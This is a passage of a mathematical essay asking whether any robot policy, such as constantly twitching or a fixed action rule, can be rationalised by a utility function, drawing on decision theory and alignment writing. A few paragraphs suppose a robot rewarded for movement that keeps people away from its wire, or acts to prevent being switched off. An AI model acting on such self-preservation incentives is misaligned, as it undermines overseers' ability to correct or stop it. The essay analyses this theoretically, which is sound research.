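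Shah accepted the caveat. He had been assuming an infinite run with no terminal states, and in that case, he said, either construction works.

The two remedies differ once the robot has broken the rule. Suppose an electrical fault causes it to repair when it should have beeped. Under Krueger's remedy, everything it does from then on scores 0, so the function no longer favours following the rule. Under a steep discount, obeying the rule is still the only best course for the rest of the run. Krueger connected his caveat with a question he had raised a few days earlier, whether a policy needs to specify actions for impossible histories. If it does, and we want the utility function to account for all those actions, the steep discount does better. If we only care about a robot that never breaks the rule, both remedies make obeying it the only best course.

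The problem with endings arises only for an agent that looks ahead. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which examines whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) pair the same kind of function with an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This agent reproduces the policy exactly. An overheated motor doesn't affect its choices, because the agent ignores later rewards. The reward depends on the current state of the world, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the state can encode the whole history.

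### Policies that leave the choice to chance

So far, every policy has prescribed a single action for each history. A policy can also assign probabilities to actions, and Leike and colleagues' definition allows this. For example, a robot might flip a fair coin at every step while its wire is cut, beeping on heads and repairing on tails. No utility function can strictly rationalise this policy.

Flipping a coin between plans can tie for the highest expected utility, but it can never be the only best option, because an average is never larger than the largest number in it. Suppose the robot flips its coin only once, to choose between two plans from the earlier table. With γ = 1/4, beeping for ever has a rank utility of 4/3, and repairing at once and then twitching for ever has a rank utility of 2/3. The coin flip has an expected utility of 1, which is less than the 4/3 from beeping. If we changed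 the utilities so that both plans were worth 1, the flip would also be worth 1 and would only tie with them.

Flipping a coin at each step gives the same probabilities as making all the flips before the start and writing the results in a table. With three steps, two actions at each step and nothing to observe in between, there are eight possible tables, each with probability 1/8. The expected utility of the coin-flipping policy is the average over these eight tables, so at least one table does at least as well as the policy, and the policy is optimal only if all eight tables are.

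The same fact appears in the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents trained by reward. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) states that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, even when policies can depend on the whole history. For the simpler case where the agent sees the full state of the world, *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) explains that the optimal policies are those that choose only actions with the highest achievable value in each state, with any probabilities among tied actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that how an agent breaks such a tie does not affect its total.

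A utility function therefore can't account for the robot's particular probabilities. If we adapt Shah's function to give 1 for either a beep or a repair, flipping a fair coin is optimal, but so are flipping a biased coin and always beeping. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested weighting a randomised agent's preferences between its options. Suppose a robot beeps with probability 0.7 and repairs with probability 0.3, and we make a beep worth 0.7 and a repair worth 0.3. The robot's mixture then scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per step, so it isn't optimal, because always beeping scores 0.7.

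Fitting a function to the results afterwards doesn't help either. Suppose the fair coin produces a beep and then two repairs. A function that gives 1 for each of those actions at its own step gives this run a score of 3. But before the first flip, the coin-flipping policy had an even chance of matching the function at each step, so its expected score was only 1.5. A robot certain to beep once and then repair twice would have scored 3. The function strictly rationalises that robot's behaviour, which the coin-flipper matched only by chance.

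A score can single out the fair coin only if it depends on the probabilities themselves. If p is the probability of beeping, the quantity p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so rewarding it would make the fair coin the only best choice. But that score is not an expected utility, which assigns a number to each outcome and then averages those numbers.

Another option is to stop assuming that the agent maximises. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a common model of imperfect human choice, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of taking an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. In this model, a robot that beeps with probability 0.7 and repairs with probability 0.3 must value beeping about 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 7/3) more than repairing. The value gap now determines the probabilities, but the robot often takes the action it values less.

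Much behaviour that looks random causes no difficulty, because it comes from a deterministic calculation. An ordinary computer's random number generator calculates all its results from a starting number called a seed. Given the seed, the robot's next action is fixed, so Shah's function with a steep discount strictly rationalises its behaviour. The same is true of Shah's third agent, whose table someone filled in by rolling dice before the agent started. If the random number generator that Shah imagined connecting to motor controls drew its numbers from a physical source such as radioactive decay, a utility function could rationalise its policy only weakly.

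## Why does this rule have a utility function when some lexicographic preferences have none?

In economics, lexicographic preferences usually give one attribute of an option absolute priority over another. A buyer with such preferences might always take the safer of two motors, and compare noise only if the motors are equally safe. The twitch-first rule uses the dictionary only to list the actions in order, without comparing their attributes, and we can always number a finite list.

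A rule that gives one attribute absolute priority over another can still have a utility function. If the buyer rates safety and quietness in whole numbers from 0 to 9, then 10 × safety + quietness gives the right ranking. A motor rated 7 for safety and 0 for quietness scores 70, while one rated 6 and 9 scores 69. Dictionary order gives the first letter of a name the same priority over the second. Because there are only 26 letters, we could score names of up to ten letters by reading them as ten-digit numbers in base 27, with a blank as the extra digit.

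This method fails if the buyer ignores small differences, if the ratings are continuous, or if the buyer has to choose between risky options.

### Ignoring small differences

Suppose the safety ratings are imprecise, so the buyer ignores a difference of 1 and compares quietness instead. The shop has motors A, B and C, whose (safety, quietness) ratings are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1).

- Between A and B, safety differs by only 1, so the buyer takes A, which is quieter.
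- Between B and C, safety again differs by 1, so the buyer takes B.
- Between A and C, safety differs by 2, so the buyer takes C.

A utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. These comparisons also don't settle the choice when the shop offers all three motors at once, because each motor loses to another. The threshold causes the cycle, because if every difference in safety counted, C would rank first, B second and A third.

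*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) uses the term "lexicographic semiorder" for this kind of rule. Tversky described an employer who prefers the more intelligent of two applicants. If their IQ scores are within 3 points of each other, the employer treats the scores as equal and takes the more experienced applicant.

Tversky also tested whether people choose this way. He made five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. He expected some people to ignore a 1/24 difference in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

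He selected eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates whose early choices suggested this pattern, and each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight made majority choices that violated transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them. The first participant chose the gamble with the larger prize at least 75% of the time in every neighbouring pair, but chose the one with the better chance of winning 85% of the time when comparing the two ends of the series.

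The pattern also depended on the size of the gaps in probability, as expected with a threshold. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps.

*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking. That dispute is about how people choose; if an agent does follow the threshold rule, no utility function can represent its choices between the three motors. The twitch-first rule has no threshold, so its choices can't form such a cycle.

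### Continuous scales

Some lexicographic preferences have no utility function even without a threshold. Suppose a robot can make a beep with any loudness x and length y between 0 and 1. It prefers the louder of two beeps, or the longer one if they are equally loud. These preferences are complete and transitive, but there is no way to assign real numbers to the beeps so that a preferred beep always gets a higher number.

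A chapter by the economist Gerard Debreu in a 1954 book discusses when a numerical function can represent a ranking. *Decision Processes* (Suppes, 1955), a review of that book, mentions the lexicographic order on the points of a plane as a ranking that no such function can represent. We can prove this by supposing that a utility function u exists and deriving a contradiction.

1. At any loudness x, the robot prefers the longest beep to the shortest, so u(x, 1) > u(x, 0). There is therefore an interval of numbers between the two utilities.
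2. Intervals for different loudnesses never overlap. For example, the robot prefers the shortest beep at loudness 0.4 to the longest at 0.3, so the interval for 0.4 lies entirely above the one for 0.3.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Because the intervals don't overlap, each loudness gets a different rational number.
4. We can put all the rational numbers in one endless list, for example by starting with those that have the smallest numerators and denominators. We could therefore list all the loudnesses too.
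5. But no list contains every number between 0 and 1. Given any list, we can write a decimal made of 4s and 5s that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on. This decimal isn't on the list, so u can't exist.

The proof uses only two lengths, 0 and 1, so when loudness takes priority and can vary continuously, no utility function exists even if the second attribute is only yes-or-no. One does exist if the priority is reversed. If the robot cared first about whether its lamp was on and then about loudness, its utility could be the loudness, with 2 added when the lamp is on.

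A single choice among finitely many actions needs only finitely many utility values, but even a robot with three actions has too many possible endless runs to list. The rank utility can still order these runs because each step has only finitely many possible scores. With γ = 1/4, runs that begin with a repair have totals between 0 and 2/3, those that begin with a beep between 1 and 5/3, and those that begin with a twitch between 2 and 8/3. These ranges don't overlap, and each contains three smaller, separate ranges for the second action, and so on for later actions.

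There are three possible first actions, at most nine possible pairs of first and second actions, and so on. We can therefore list all the finite beginnings of runs. Two different runs first differ at some finite step, and from then on their totals lie in separate ranges, so we never need more separate intervals than we can list.

With continuous controls, Debreu's problem can appear after only two steps. Suppose the robot sets a dial to x at the first step and to y at the second, and uses y only to break ties in x. It then ranks pairs of settings as the other robot ranked beeps, so no discount factor is steep enough to represent this ranking. Shah's function can still rationalise whatever the robot does, because it only has to score the prescribed setting above the others, without ranking the others against each other.

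We could also allow utilities that aren't real numbers. If δ is a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number, then x + δy ranks the beeps correctly, because no difference in length can outweigh a difference in loudness. Rizza uses number systems of this kind to derive an uncountable family of utility functions for the lexicographic order on the plane.

### Absolute priority under risk

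A utility function can fail under risk even when there are only three outcomes. Suppose a robot's owner likes twitches but won't accept any extra risk of fire to get more of them. When the outcome is certain, utilities of 10 for ten twitches, 5 for five twitches and −1000 for a fire rank the three outcomes correctly. But their expected values don't always rank lotteries correctly, because the owner's preferences violate the continuity axiom.

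That axiom requires some mixture of the best and worst of three lotteries to be exactly as good as the middle one. Here the middle one is five twitches, and the mixture gives ten twitches with probability α and a fire with probability 1 − α. If α = 1, the mixture is ten twitches for certain, which the owner prefers to five. If α is below 1, the mixture carries a risk of fire, so the owner prefers the five twitches. No value of α makes the mixture exactly as good as five twitches.

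With the utilities 10, 5 and −1000, by contrast, the two options tie when 10α − 1000(1 − α) = 5, which gives α = 1005/1010. An owner with these utilities would accept an almost 0.5% risk of fire in exchange for five extra twitches. Lowering the utility of a fire to −1,000,000 would reduce the acceptable risk to about five in a million, but no finite utility would reduce it to zero.

No other real-valued function can represent the owner's preferences either, even one that doesn't average over outcomes. The probability of avoiding a fire can take any value between 0 and 1, so it plays the same role as loudness in Debreu's example.

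In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped continuity and kept the other three conditions. As stated in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), his theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if we can give each outcome a vector (a row of numbers) so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average vector. The higher of two vectors is the one with the larger number in the first entry where they differ.

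For the owner, a fire can have the vector (−1, 0), five twitches (0, 5) and ten twitches (0, 10). A plan that gives a 99% chance of ten twitches and a 1% chance of fire then has the average

0.99 × (0, 10) + 0.01 × (−1, 0) = (−0.01, 9.9).

The plan that guarantees five twitches has the vector (0, 5), which beats the plan for ten twitches on the first entry. If it also carried a 1% risk of fire, its vector would be (−0.01, 4.95). The first entries would then tie, and the plan for ten twitches would win on the second.

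Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) explain in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* that with n outcomes, the utility vectors need at most n − 1 entries, so three outcomes need at most two. The probabilities of n outcomes add up to 1, so n − 1 of them are enough to describe a lottery. Each new entry only has to separate lotteries that tie on all the earlier ones, and the set of tied lotteries loses at least one dimension each time. With infinitely many outcomes, the vectors may need infinitely many entries unless we add another axiom.

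Blume and colleagues also describe an example of such preferences from John Chipman's work on investment. An investor first minimises the probability of ruin, then maximises expected wealth among the investments that tie. If no two investments have the same probability of ruin, expected wealth never affects the choice. The same would be true of the robot's owner if every extra twitch slightly warmed the wiring.

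### Absolute priority over time

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to agents that act repeatedly. Their agent ranks sequences of events, and they add an axiom called memorylessness. It requires that a past event leave the agent's ranking of possible futures unchanged, unless the event makes all futures equally good. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ then has the form

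u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) × u(τ).

This resembles an ordinary discounted total, except that the reward r(e) is a vector and a matrix Γ(e) replaces the discount factor. The matrix rescales the entries of u(τ) and can add multiples of higher-priority entries to lower-priority ones. A further axiom about timing allows a single discount factor γ to replace the matrix.

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries an agent's vectors need. Shakerinava and colleagues derive that exactly two are needed from an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, some outcome is so bad that mixing any positive probability of it with any safe prospects is worse than every safe lottery. The robot's owner sees fire this way. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* uses a related axiom of "incommensurable preference" and derives its result directly from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

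In the version for repeated choices, the first entry is the probability of disaster and the second is the reward from safe runs. The first entry has no discount factor, so a fire at step 100 counts as much as a fire at step 1. The second entry can have one, but it includes only rewards from safe runs, so ten twitches followed by a fire are no better than an immediate fire.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that an agent with vector rewards has a best policy that depends only on the current state and never needs to randomise, as with ordinary rewards. They contrast this with agents that maximise a reward subject to a limit on some other quantity, which may need to randomise. But the proof assumes a discount multiplier below 1 for every entry, and the multiplier for the first entry, safety, is exactly 1 until the run ends, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover their own case of a single disaster.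 A run with a fixed last step avoids the problem, because the agent can work out the best action at that step and then reason backwards.

They acknowledge that ordinary rewards may be enough for a task in a known, fixed environment. Suppose the fire risks of any two available plans are either equal or at least one percentage point apart, and their expected numbers of twitches never differ by more than 10. If we subtract 1001 for a fire, each extra percentage point of risk lowers the expected reward by 10.01, which is more than the extra twitches can make up. The rank utility similarly works because the smallest possible loss at the present step is larger than anything the robot could gain later.

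### A robot whose twitches can fail

The argument for a steep discount depends on that smallest loss, and it can fail if the loss can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the robot has only two actions, twitch and beep, and we use Taylor's function but count only successful twitches. The motor is worn, so trying to twitch now succeeds with probability ε and ruins the motor either way. A beep will bring a mechanic, after which every twitch succeeds.

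Twitching now has an expected utility of ε. Beeping now and twitching for ever afterwards scores γ/(1 − γ). The robot therefore twitches first only if

ε > γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives ε − εγ > γ, which we can rearrange as γ < ε/(1 + ε).

| Chance that a twitch succeeds (ε) | γ must be below | Choice with Taylor's γ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Twitch |
| 0.8 | 4/9 | Twitch |
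| 0.5 | 1/3 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 1/11 | Beep |
| 0.01 | 1/101 | Beep |

Taylor's discount factor of 1/3 works only if ε is above 1/2. A smaller γ works with a less reliable motor, but no positive γ works for every ε, because the robot will beep first if ε is small enough.

If ε never falls below a known minimum, such as 0.1, we can still choose a γ that works in every environment. The motor and the mechanic are the worst case, because no later step can add more than one certain twitch. The low success rate matters only because later twitches may be more reliable. If they too succeeded with probability ε, both sides of the comparison would shrink by the same factor, and any γ below 1/2 would work.

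The continuity axiom explains why some ε always defeats a given γ. Let p be one successful twitch now and none later, q be no twitch now but successful twitches forever after, and r be no twitches at all. With γ = 1/3, their utilities are 1, 1/2 and 0, so an even chance of p or r is as good as q, which is the tie in the table. An agent that preferred any chance of a twitch now, however small, to all later twitches would have no such tie, so its preferences would violate continuity.

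Vectors can represent these preferences if each step has its own entry for the expected number of successful twitches. With ε = 0.01, twitching now gives (0.01, 0, 0, …), which beats (0, 1, 1, …) on the first entry. A run of ten steps needs ten entries, and runs of unlimited length need infinitely many. These preferences satisfy memorylessness and Hausner's three conditions. Shakerinava and colleagues state both theorems with a finite number of entries, so their versions need an extra condition to exclude these preferences.

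The rank utility avoids the problem because it scores the attempt. The robot can be certain of sending the signal to twitch even if the motor then fails, so choosing to beep always lowers the utility by 1. With two actions, any γ below 1/2 makes the robot try to twitch first, however small ε is.

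## What must an agent's decision process be like for the construction to work?

The robot twitches when its processor sends a command along a wire to a motor, which moves a limb. The objector in the comment thread pointed out that this connection can break. How much a break matters depends on whether the robot's goal concerns the command or the movement.

### Commands and movements

Suppose the motor seizes after three twitches and stays that way until the robot spends a step repairing it. Each repair allows three more twitches. The robot runs for ten steps, and we count every step equally.

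| Plan | Twitch commands sent | Movements of the limb |
|---|---|---|
| Twitch at every step | 10 | 3 |
| Twitch three times, repair, and repeat | 8 | 8 |

A robot that gets a reward of 1 for each command does best by twitching throughout, and it has no reason to look after its motor. If it gets the reward for each movement instead, it does best by stopping twice for repairs, and it may also have reasons to collect spare parts or keep people away from the wire. As with the cut wire, a steep discount wouldn't stop the repairs, because the robot gives up no reward by making them.

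The objector was therefore right about robots whose goal is movement. Taylor and Shah's proposed functions avoid the problem if the actions they score are commands.

Interference can also affect commands, for example if someone is about to switch off the processor. As in the earlier alarm case, Taylor's steep discount keeps the robot from giving up a twitch now to prevent the shutdown.

A processor without power makes no choices, so it cannot be in the situation where Taylor's function failed, in which the robot could act but could not twitch. When the options are commands, that situation arises only if a fault blocks the twitch command but not the others. The only options left are then beep and repair, which brings us back to the twitch-first rule.

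### Which model of an agent?

Jessica Taylor, who defended the twitching robot in the thread, replied that an agent in a POMDP can always take any of its actions. The standard definition in the textbook section *9.5 Decision Processes* supports her claim, since it includes one set of actions for all states.

But this is a convention, and modellers sometimes drop it. Some planning software attaches conditions to actions, so that a robot near a cliff, for example, isn't allowed to make a move that could send it over the edge. Taylor's reply shows that the objection doesn't arise in one widely used model, but not that the model describes a robot with a broken wire well.

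Her other, more fundamental reply was that an AI has a utility function only relative to some model of agency. She invited the objector to write down a natural model in which the agent could not always twitch, and guessed that any such model, once written down, would have an obvious utility function that rationalises constant twitching.

The robot with the seizing motor illustrates her point about models. Suppose it sends ten twitch commands and never repairs anything. If we treat the processor as the agent and the motor as part of its surroundings, the agent twitches ten times. If we treat the whole body as the agent, it twitches three times and then stands still for seven steps. The events are the same, but the two descriptions give different policies, and a function that counts twitches fits only the first. Whether the robot maximises twitching therefore depends on where we draw the boundary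 between the agent and its surroundings.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, explains why that decision is hard. It contrasts someone acting in real life with a video game player, who sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. It calls agents like the player "dualistic". Its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI exchanges actions and observations with its environment but is never part of it.

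An embedded agent has no clearly defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of material, and can reason about and change itself. A robot that can rewire its own processor might delete the twitch command or add a new command, so its actions can change even the list of actions available to it.

This gives the objector some support. All the models Taylor knew of gave the agent a specified set of actions, but *Embedded Agency* finds dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency, so the models may agree because they share a simplification. But the survey offers no finished alternative in which the objector could have restated the worry. According to the survey, it isn't even clear what it means for an embedded agent to choose a better action than the others when it only ever takes one.

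For a simple robot with a fixed set of commands, the dualistic model seems good enough, and Taylor's defence works. The defence becomes less convincing as the robot gains the ability to alter its own hardware.

### Taylor's claim

Taylor also asked the objector to describe the process by which the real agent chooses its actions. The process would have to send the twitch signal, but it would also have to work out that the robot might break and send signals that made this less likely. She then made a general claim about any such process:

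For every reasonable process that contains a goal, there is some goal that makes the process twitch at every step.

The decision process can be arbitrarily intelligent. An agent that correctly infers it is about to break will still twitch if it has the right goal.

If the process maximises expected utility, Taylor's steeply discounted function is such a goal, provided that twitching is always available and takes up the whole step. The function works in every environment. Since the agent's beliefs amount to a description of an environment, it also works whatever the agent believes, even if those beliefs are wrong. A robot that is certain a technician will cut its wire tomorrow still twitches today.

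The claim applies only to decision processes that contain a goal and are "reasonable". The first condition excludes Shah's random number generator connected to motor controls. Taylor explained "reasonable" only by giving an example of a process she wanted to exclude, one that maximises expected utility unless that would mean always twitching, in which case it does something else.

### Why "reasonable" needs a definition

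To make the claim precise, we can treat the decision process as a planner P, which takes a goal g and returns a policy P(g). (Armstrong and Mindermann also use the term "planner".) Taylor claims that for every reasonable P, there is a goal g such that P(g) is constant twitching. This doesn't imply that twitching is a likely output, or that anyone would want to supply the goal that produces it.

Defining a reasonable planner as one that some goal can cause to twitch constantly would guarantee this, but only by making the claim true by definition, so the objector could learn nothing from it. The definition would also be oddly narrow, because it would exclude a planner that refuses to twitch constantly but admit one with the same defect, such as a refusal to beep constantly.

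Taylor's example seems to go wrong because the process rejects one policy regardless of the goal. A better definition would not mention twitching, but would require the planner to distinguish between policies only by their values under the goal.

Suppose there are finitely many policies and that a goal assigns a value to each. A relabelling σ is a rearrangement of the policies, such as swapping constant twitching with constant beeping. Write σg for the goal that gives the policy σ(π) the value that g gave π. The condition is that, for every relabelling σ and every goal g without ties,

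P(σg) = σ(P(g)).

If we swap the values of two policies, the planner's choice must swap in the same way. The table applies this test to a maximiser and to Taylor's unreasonable process, for a robot with three policies.

| Values of the policies | Maximiser returns | Unreasonable process returns |
|---|---|---|
| Beep 3, repair 2, twitch 1 | Always beep | Always beep |
| Twitch 3, repair 2, beep 1 | Always twitch | Always repair |

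The lower row swaps the values of twitching and beeping. Both processes chose to beep before the swap, so the condition requires both to twitch after it. The maximiser twitches, but the unreasonable process chooses the next-best policy, repairing, and so breaks the condition.

### The proof

If a planner meets the condition, some goal can make it produce any policy we like.

1. Take any goal g without ties, and let π₀ be the policy that the planner returns for it.
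2. Let π* be the policy we want. If π₀ is already π*, we have finished.
3. Otherwise, let σ be the relabelling that swaps π₀ with π* and leaves every other policy alone.
4. By the condition, P(σg) = σ(P(g)) = σ(π₀) = π*. So σg is a goal that makes the planner return π*.

Nothing here depends on what π* is. It may be constant twitching, the twitch-first rule or a table that someone filled in by rolling dice. (Alex Turner's work on power-seeking also uses arguments that swap the values of different options.)

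The condition has to exclude ties because otherwise no planner that returns a single policy could satisfy it. Suppose twitching and beeping are both worth 3 and the planner returns twitching. Swapping their values leaves the goal unchanged, so the planner must return twitching again, but a condition that covered ties would require it to return beeping.

We can extend the argument to planners that choose at random. If some goal makes the planner beep constantly with probability 0.9, the swapped goal makes it twitch constantly with probability 0.9. A planner that ignores its goal and chooses each of the three policies with probability 1/3 also treats policies alike, but no goal will make it twitch reliably. Taylor's claim holds for a random planner that treats policies alike only if at least one goal leads it to choose some policy with certainty.

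The condition rules out a planner that favours some policies for reasons that are not in the goal. It does not require the planner to be competent either. A planner that always takes the lowest-value policy satisfies it, and we can make that planner twitch by giving twitching the lowest value.

The condition is also much stronger than the claim needs. Three policies have six possible rankings without ties. A planner that uses only the ranking returns one of the three policies for each, so there are 3⁶ = 729 such planners. Only three of them satisfy the condition, because once we know whether a planner picks the best, middle or worst policy from one ranking, relabelling the policies determines its picks from the other five. But only 2⁶ = 64 planners never return constant twitching. The other 665 return it for at least one ranking, so Taylor's claim is true of them, though the condition excludes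 all but three.

### When the world involves chance

The proof allows a goal to assign any values to the policies. A utility function over histories can do this in a deterministic world, because each policy leads to exactly one history (ignoring differences between policies that never affect behaviour). It may not be able to do so if outcomes depend on chance.

Suppose the lamp shows green or red with equal probability and the robot then acts once, by twitching or beeping. There are four policies. Write TB for "twitch on green, beep on red", and name the others in the same way. The value of each policy is the average of what it earns on green and what it earns on red, so

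V(TT) + V(BB) = V(TB) + V(BT),

because each side includes both actions on both colours. The values TT = 3, BT = 2, TB = 1 and BB = 0 satisfy this equation. If we swap the values of TT and TB, the left side becomes 1 and the right side 5, so no utility function over histories produces the relabelled goal.

We can avoid this problem by swapping actions instead of whole policies. Swapping twitch with beep on green exchanges the values of TT and BT, and those of TB and BB. This gives TT = 2, BT = 3, TB = 0 and BB = 1, which satisfies the equation again. These swaps are enough for the proof, which only needs relabellings that can turn the planner's choice into any other policy. For example, swapping the actions on both colours turns BB into TT.

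In longer runs even these swaps can fail, because a twitch and a beep may lead to different observations and so to different later choices. The general proof then requires a planner that accepts values for whole policies. An expected utility maximiser doesn't need the general proof, since it already twitches when given Taylor's function.

### Sensible planners that break the condition

Engineers would happily build some planners that don't treat policies alike. Suppose a robot's motor burns out if the robot twitches ten times in a row, so its builders program the planner to discard every policy that does this and maximise utility among the rest. The precaution is sensible, but it means that no goal will make the planner twitch constantly over a run of ten steps or more. Taylor's unreasonable process likewise maximises utility except where that would mean constant twitching. So if "reasonable"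 means "sensible to build", her claim is false.

A defender of the claim could reply that the ban isn't really part of the planner. There are other places to put it:

- In the goal, as a large penalty for the tenth twitch in a row. The planner is then an ordinary maximiser, and someone could give it another goal without the penalty, which would make it twitch constantly.
- In the menu, by removing "twitch" after nine twitches in a row. Constant twitching is then no longer a possible policy. Its nearest equivalent is the twitch-first rule, under which the robot twitches nine times, beeps once and starts again.

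An observer could not tell from the robot's behaviour alone which arrangement the builders had used. So whether the claim holds for a given machine depends partly on how we divide the machine into a goal, a menu and a planner. I think this weakens the claim as a statement about machines, but it does not affect the proof. Even with the ban inside the planner, the swap argument works among the permitted policies, so if the planner treats those policies alike, there is a goal for each one that will produce it.

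The objector may have been thinking of a planner that protects its motor whatever its goal. Suppose it adds 5 to the value of any policy that keeps the motor sound, and only constant repairing does. If the goal gives twitching 3, beeping 2 and repairing 1, the totals are 3, 2 and 6, and the robot repairs. If we swap the values of twitching and repairing, the totals are 1, 2 and 8, and the robot still repairs, which breaks the condition. But if the goal gives twitching 10 and leaves beeping at 2 and repairing at 1, the robot twitches. A fixed bonus therefore doesn't refute Taylor's claim as long as goals can assign large enough values. If protecting the motor had absolute priority, as avoiding fire does for the robot's owner, the robot would repair however highly the goal valued twitching.

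### Planners with limited search

A planner may also fail to produce a policy because it never considers it. For the robot with three actions and a two-colour lamp, a policy for three steps covers 2 + 12 + 72 = 86 histories. It has to assign one of three actions to each, so there are 3⁸⁶ policies, or about 10⁴¹. A planner that checked a billion of them every second would need about 10³² seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. (Reasoning backwards from the last step is much quicker, because the planner then makes one choice for each of the 86 histories.)

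Suppose a planner looks only at the first million policies on some list and returns the best of them. No goal can make it return a policy further down. If the list starts with the policies that have the shortest descriptions, constant twitching and the twitch-first rule should both come early, but a table of dice rolls probably won't be in the first million. Taylor's claim concerns only constant twitching, so it would be true of this planner. The wider claim, that for every policy there is a goal that produces it, would be false.

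Other planners improve a policy gradually. Suppose a planner starts with five beeps in a row, changes one action at a time and keeps each change that raises the total. Its result can depend on the starting policy, so it doesn't treat policies alike. Taylor's claim still holds for it. If the goal gives 1 for each twitch, every change from a beep to a twitch raises the total, and after five such changes the robot twitches at every step.

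The choice of goal matters here in a way it did not for a perfect maximiser. A goal that gives 1 for twitching at all five steps and 0 for anything else also strictly rationalises constant twitching. But changing one beep to a twitch leaves the total at 0, so this planner finds no improvement and goes on beeping. For a limited planner to follow a policy, the goal must both make that policy the single best one and lead the planner's search towards it.

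### Planners that reason about themselves

An embedded agent can break the condition for another reason. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own program, wants only money, and has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it better off, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5, though we would expect no such proof to turn up.

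The agent proves the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so if the agent takes the $5, the part about the $10 is true. A proof of the whole statement would therefore cause the agent to take the $5, which would make the statement true. Löb's theorem allows this seemingly circular reasoning: if we can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, we can prove the statement itself.

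The survey traces the mistake to an asymmetry between the two actions. The agent takes one if it finds a proof and the other by default. If we swapped the values of the two bills, the agent would take the same bill as before, but our condition requires it to take the other one.

A twitching robot could make a related mistake. One common way to estimate the effect of a repair is to divide the probability of "repair and a given result" by the probability of "repair". If the robot is certain that it will twitch, the second probability is 0 and the division is impossible. Adding a little uncertainty may not help. In a similar example in the survey, the agent would leave its usual path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it associates the other path with being damaged. A robot that reasoned this way might keep twitching because it expected repairs to go badly, even if its goal was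 to keep its limb moving and a repair would have done that better.

Such a robot twitches constantly even without the special goal that Taylor offered to construct. Her claim still holds, because it only requires that some goal lead to twitching, but the goal no longer explains why the robot twitches.

### What the planner accepts as a goal

A planner can't produce more policies than it has possible goals. A chess program whose only setting is whether to play for a win or a draw has at most two policies, and there may be no way to make it always play the alphabetically first legal move. The proof by swapping therefore needs a planner that accepts the swapped goal as well as the original one.

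Taylor's claim and Shah's function both assume that goals can refer to actions. The standard model permits this, since the reward in *9.5 Decision Processes* depends on the action as well as on the states before and after it. A planner that accepted only goals about the resulting state would be harder to steer. Once the motor has seized, a command to twitch and a command to do nothing may leave the world in exactly the same state, in which case every such goal would have to give them the same value.

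## Does the construction survive if goals may concern only outcomes?

Several readers answered Shah by proposing that a utility function should score only states of the world, not actions or whole histories. They thought this was what people had always meant by calling an agent a maximiser. Such a function can assign value to an open door or a charged battery, but not to beeping for its own sake.

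In the intended setting, as one commenter described it, a fixed boundary separates the agent from its environment, the effects of the agent's actions are initially unknown, and the states contain no log of past actions. This setting excludes Shah's function, which rewards actions.

### The same command with opposite results

Suppose the robot's twitch wire is damaged beyond repair. The robot can only beep or attempt a repair, and neither leaves any trace on the robot. A control box opens or shuts a door in response to these actions. The box has two settings, and the robot's lamp shows which one is active. Once the door has moved, the box resets and the lamp goes out, so the final state is either "door open" (X) or "door shut" (Y), with no sign of the earlier setting.

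| Setting | Beep leads to | Repair leads to | Rule's choice | A strict rationalisation needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | X | Y | Beep | u(X) > u(Y) |
| Red | Y | X | Beep | u(Y) > u(X) |

No utility function can meet both requirements. If u(X) = u(Y), the rule maximises expected utility, but so does any other way of choosing between the two commands, so the rationalisation is only weak. A steep discount doesn't help, because the robot makes just one choice.

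Constant twitching has the same problem. Suppose each twitch flips a light switch and a beep leaves the switch alone. With one step left, a robot that always twitches turns the light off if it is on, and on if it is off. A utility function over final states fits this behaviour only if it assigns both states the same utility.

If the box were always on green, a preference for open doors would strictly rationalise beeping. We could find out whether the robot had that preference by changing the setting. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a similar test on rats, in which psychologists move the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it had a goal and not just a habit. By this test, the twitch-first rule is a habit.

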